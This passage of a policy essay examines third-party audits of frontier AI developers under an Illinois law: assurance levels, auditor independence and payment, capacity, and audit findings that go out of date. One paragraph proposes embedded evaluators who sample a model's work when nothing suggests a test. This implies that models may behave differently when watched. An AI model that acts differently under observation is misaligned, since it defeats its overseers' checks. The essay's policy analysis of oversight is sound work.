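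A January 2026 paper estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain. Even if the technology were ready for the first Illinois audits, auditors would need practice with it before anyone could rely on their conclusions.

### Which level the Illinois law permits

The Illinois law names no level of assurance, so the answer depends on how strictly a court or the attorney general reads it.

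A lenient reading of the law would permit an audit close to AAL-1. An auditor could spend a few weeks reading the framework and transparency reports, interview the responsible managers and rely on written statements for the rest. If she ran no tests, her work would fall short even of AAL-1, which includes black-box testing, but the law does not expressly rule this out.

Two requirements support a stricter reading. First, the auditor must cover all of Section 10, including the developer's internal controls and its internal use of models, which an audit of one system could not do. Second, the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If some established standards would not recognise AAL-1 work as an audit, a court could conclude that Illinois requires more than AAL-1. But Brundage and colleagues point out that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed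 criteria exist yet for auditing frontier AI, so it is hard to say what generally accepted practice is.

The law would allow an auditor to work at AAL-2 if the developer gave her access to its models as well as its documents. Suppose the framework requires two executives to approve each release. At AAL-1, she might accept a written statement that they always do, whereas at AAL-2 she could examine the records of all 12 releases that year and find two approvals dated after release. She could not demand the full white-box access and continuous monitoring of AAL-3, because the law entitles her only to what she reasonably needs for a yearly audit.

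The wording therefore permits audits from slightly below AAL-1 to about AAL-2. The report must describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, so readers will be able to judge where a particular audit falls unless the developer redacts too much of that description.

### Who counts as a qualified auditor

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has hired a few specialists could qualify. Auditors don't need a licence, accreditation or state approval before starting.

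The law includes some safeguards for auditors' independence. The developer and the audit firm cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The report must name everyone who took part, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring a signature improves the work. But the law does not require a firm to wait between working for a developer and auditing it, or expressly prevent a firm from auditing controls that it helped to design. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, bars auditors who have recently sold the company related services.

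Other states have taken different approaches. Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five "independent verification organisations" in a multi-year pilot, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. State approval gives customers more reason to trust these organisations than a developer's own choice would. A certificate would also give a company some defence in court, though not a complete one, so CDT's warning that outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people applies especially here. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* reports that California state senator Jerry McNerney and assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan are working together on standards for independent assessments.

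The federal government has asked for outside assessment without defining it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, writes that the vice president praised the government's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

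Desai explains that the accord calls on developers to have outside auditors or evaluators check whether their controls work, but does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could meet this commitment by hiring a team of specialists for six months or its former consultant for two weeks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent checks on the quality of audits.

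Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her company would benefit if such rules became standard. Her description of the gap is still convincing, and the remedies resemble those of Brundage and colleagues, who want an accreditation programme for auditors and a body that inspects audits and can withdraw accreditation. Some of those authors also work for organisations that assess AI systems. Almost everyone with enough expertise to design the rules has a stake in them, which is a good reason for a public body to make the final decision.

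### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Banning fees that depend on the result removes the crudest incentive to be lenient, but an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be. The law doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve or require a developer to explain why it replaced one, so it does little to prevent developers from shopping for a favorable opinion.

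Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit firm should avoid depending heavily on any one client. Other fields often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. A firm that audits only frontier developers would find it difficult to meet such a limit. If it audited all six companies that signed the White House accord, for equal fees, each would provide about 17% of its income. It would have to audit other kinds of company as well, or regulators would have to accept a higher limit.

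A more thorough remedy is to stop developers from paying their auditors, and perhaps from choosing them. Brundage and colleagues called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026 and would require another source of payment at AAL-3 and above. For example, a state could collect a fee from every large developer and assign auditors itself. Illinois already divides the cost of administering the Act among large developers, so it could collect the fee the same way.

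The Institute for Law and AI objects to letting developers pick and pay their own certifiers, and proposes mandatory insurance instead. An insurer that has to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to find out how likely one is. That incentive weakens if the policy covers only a small part of the damage. Suppose the chance of a $20 billion catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 each year. The expected loss is $20 million a year, but an insurer that pays at most $1 billion expects to lose only $1 million. It would have little financial reason to spend $2 million on an audit, even though the audit would be worth the money to society. Insurance would therefore work better for moderate accidents than for the catastrophes that Illinois wants to prevent.

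### Finding enough auditors

AI assurance is a young profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and its work as largely ad hoc. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the 2028 start gave auditors about a year and a half from the Illinois bill's passage to build the necessary expertise. By December 2026, about 13 months remained.

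Expertise and independence are hard to combine because many specialists in frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit. Excluding them all could leave too few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the audited company but let other specialists take part if they disclose their shares. Someone who left a developer recently could work on a narrow technical question without leading the audit. Illinois applies its ban on financial interests to the audit firm and requires disclosure for individuals, so it might allow even a lead auditor to own shares.

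Firms could also share the work. An accounting firm might examine the developer's controls while a specialist laboratory tests its models, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole report. This should increase audit capacity faster than training people to do both jobs. The lead auditor would still need to understand the specialists' results well enough to notice if they had tested the wrong version of a model.

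Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before audits become mandatory. A trial would give auditors practice and show developers which records they lack. But developers may then want to hire only the first few firms to gain experience, and those firms' methods may become accepted practice before anyone has checked whether they find real problems.

### Findings that expire

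A yearly audit can go out of date quickly. If a developer releases a new model every six weeks, it will release eight more in the year after the auditor finishes testing. Illinois requires a transparency report with each one, but the developer writes the report, and the auditor may not examine it for many months.

Brundage and colleagues propose different schedules for different kinds of evidence. An auditor could examine matters that change slowly, such as the authority of safety staff, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the system that customers use for changes. Each conclusion would lapse when the conditions it depends on changed, so a finding that a model is safe with a certain filter would end as soon as the developer replaced that filter. The developer and auditor would first have to agree on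 which changes matter, since a model that changed daily could otherwise lose its certificate every day.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. An embedded evaluator could examine a model before its release, notice changes as they happen and sample its work when nothing in the context suggests a test, which an auditor who visits once a year mostly cannot do.

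Embedding evaluators could also make them less independent. They would work every day beside the people they assess, might hope for jobs with them, and would depend on the company for access. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) sorts assessment methods by scope and independence and finds that each involves a trade-off between access and credibility. The risk to evaluators' independence would be smaller if an outside body chose and paid them, moved them between companies, and barred them from taking jobs at those companies for some time afterwards.

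Redaction could undo much of the benefit of deeper access, because the evaluator sees more that the company can call a trade secret. Suppose she learns that managers overruled the company's safety staff before a release, and the company removes the finding from her report by claiming it reveals a confidential product decision. The public would then know less than it might have learned from an outsider with less access but full freedom to publish. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would send the unredacted report to an oversight body, which could act on the finding without revealing it. Illinois could do the same for its yearly audits by giving the attorney general the full report, which the Act already exempts from disclosure under the state's freedom of information law.
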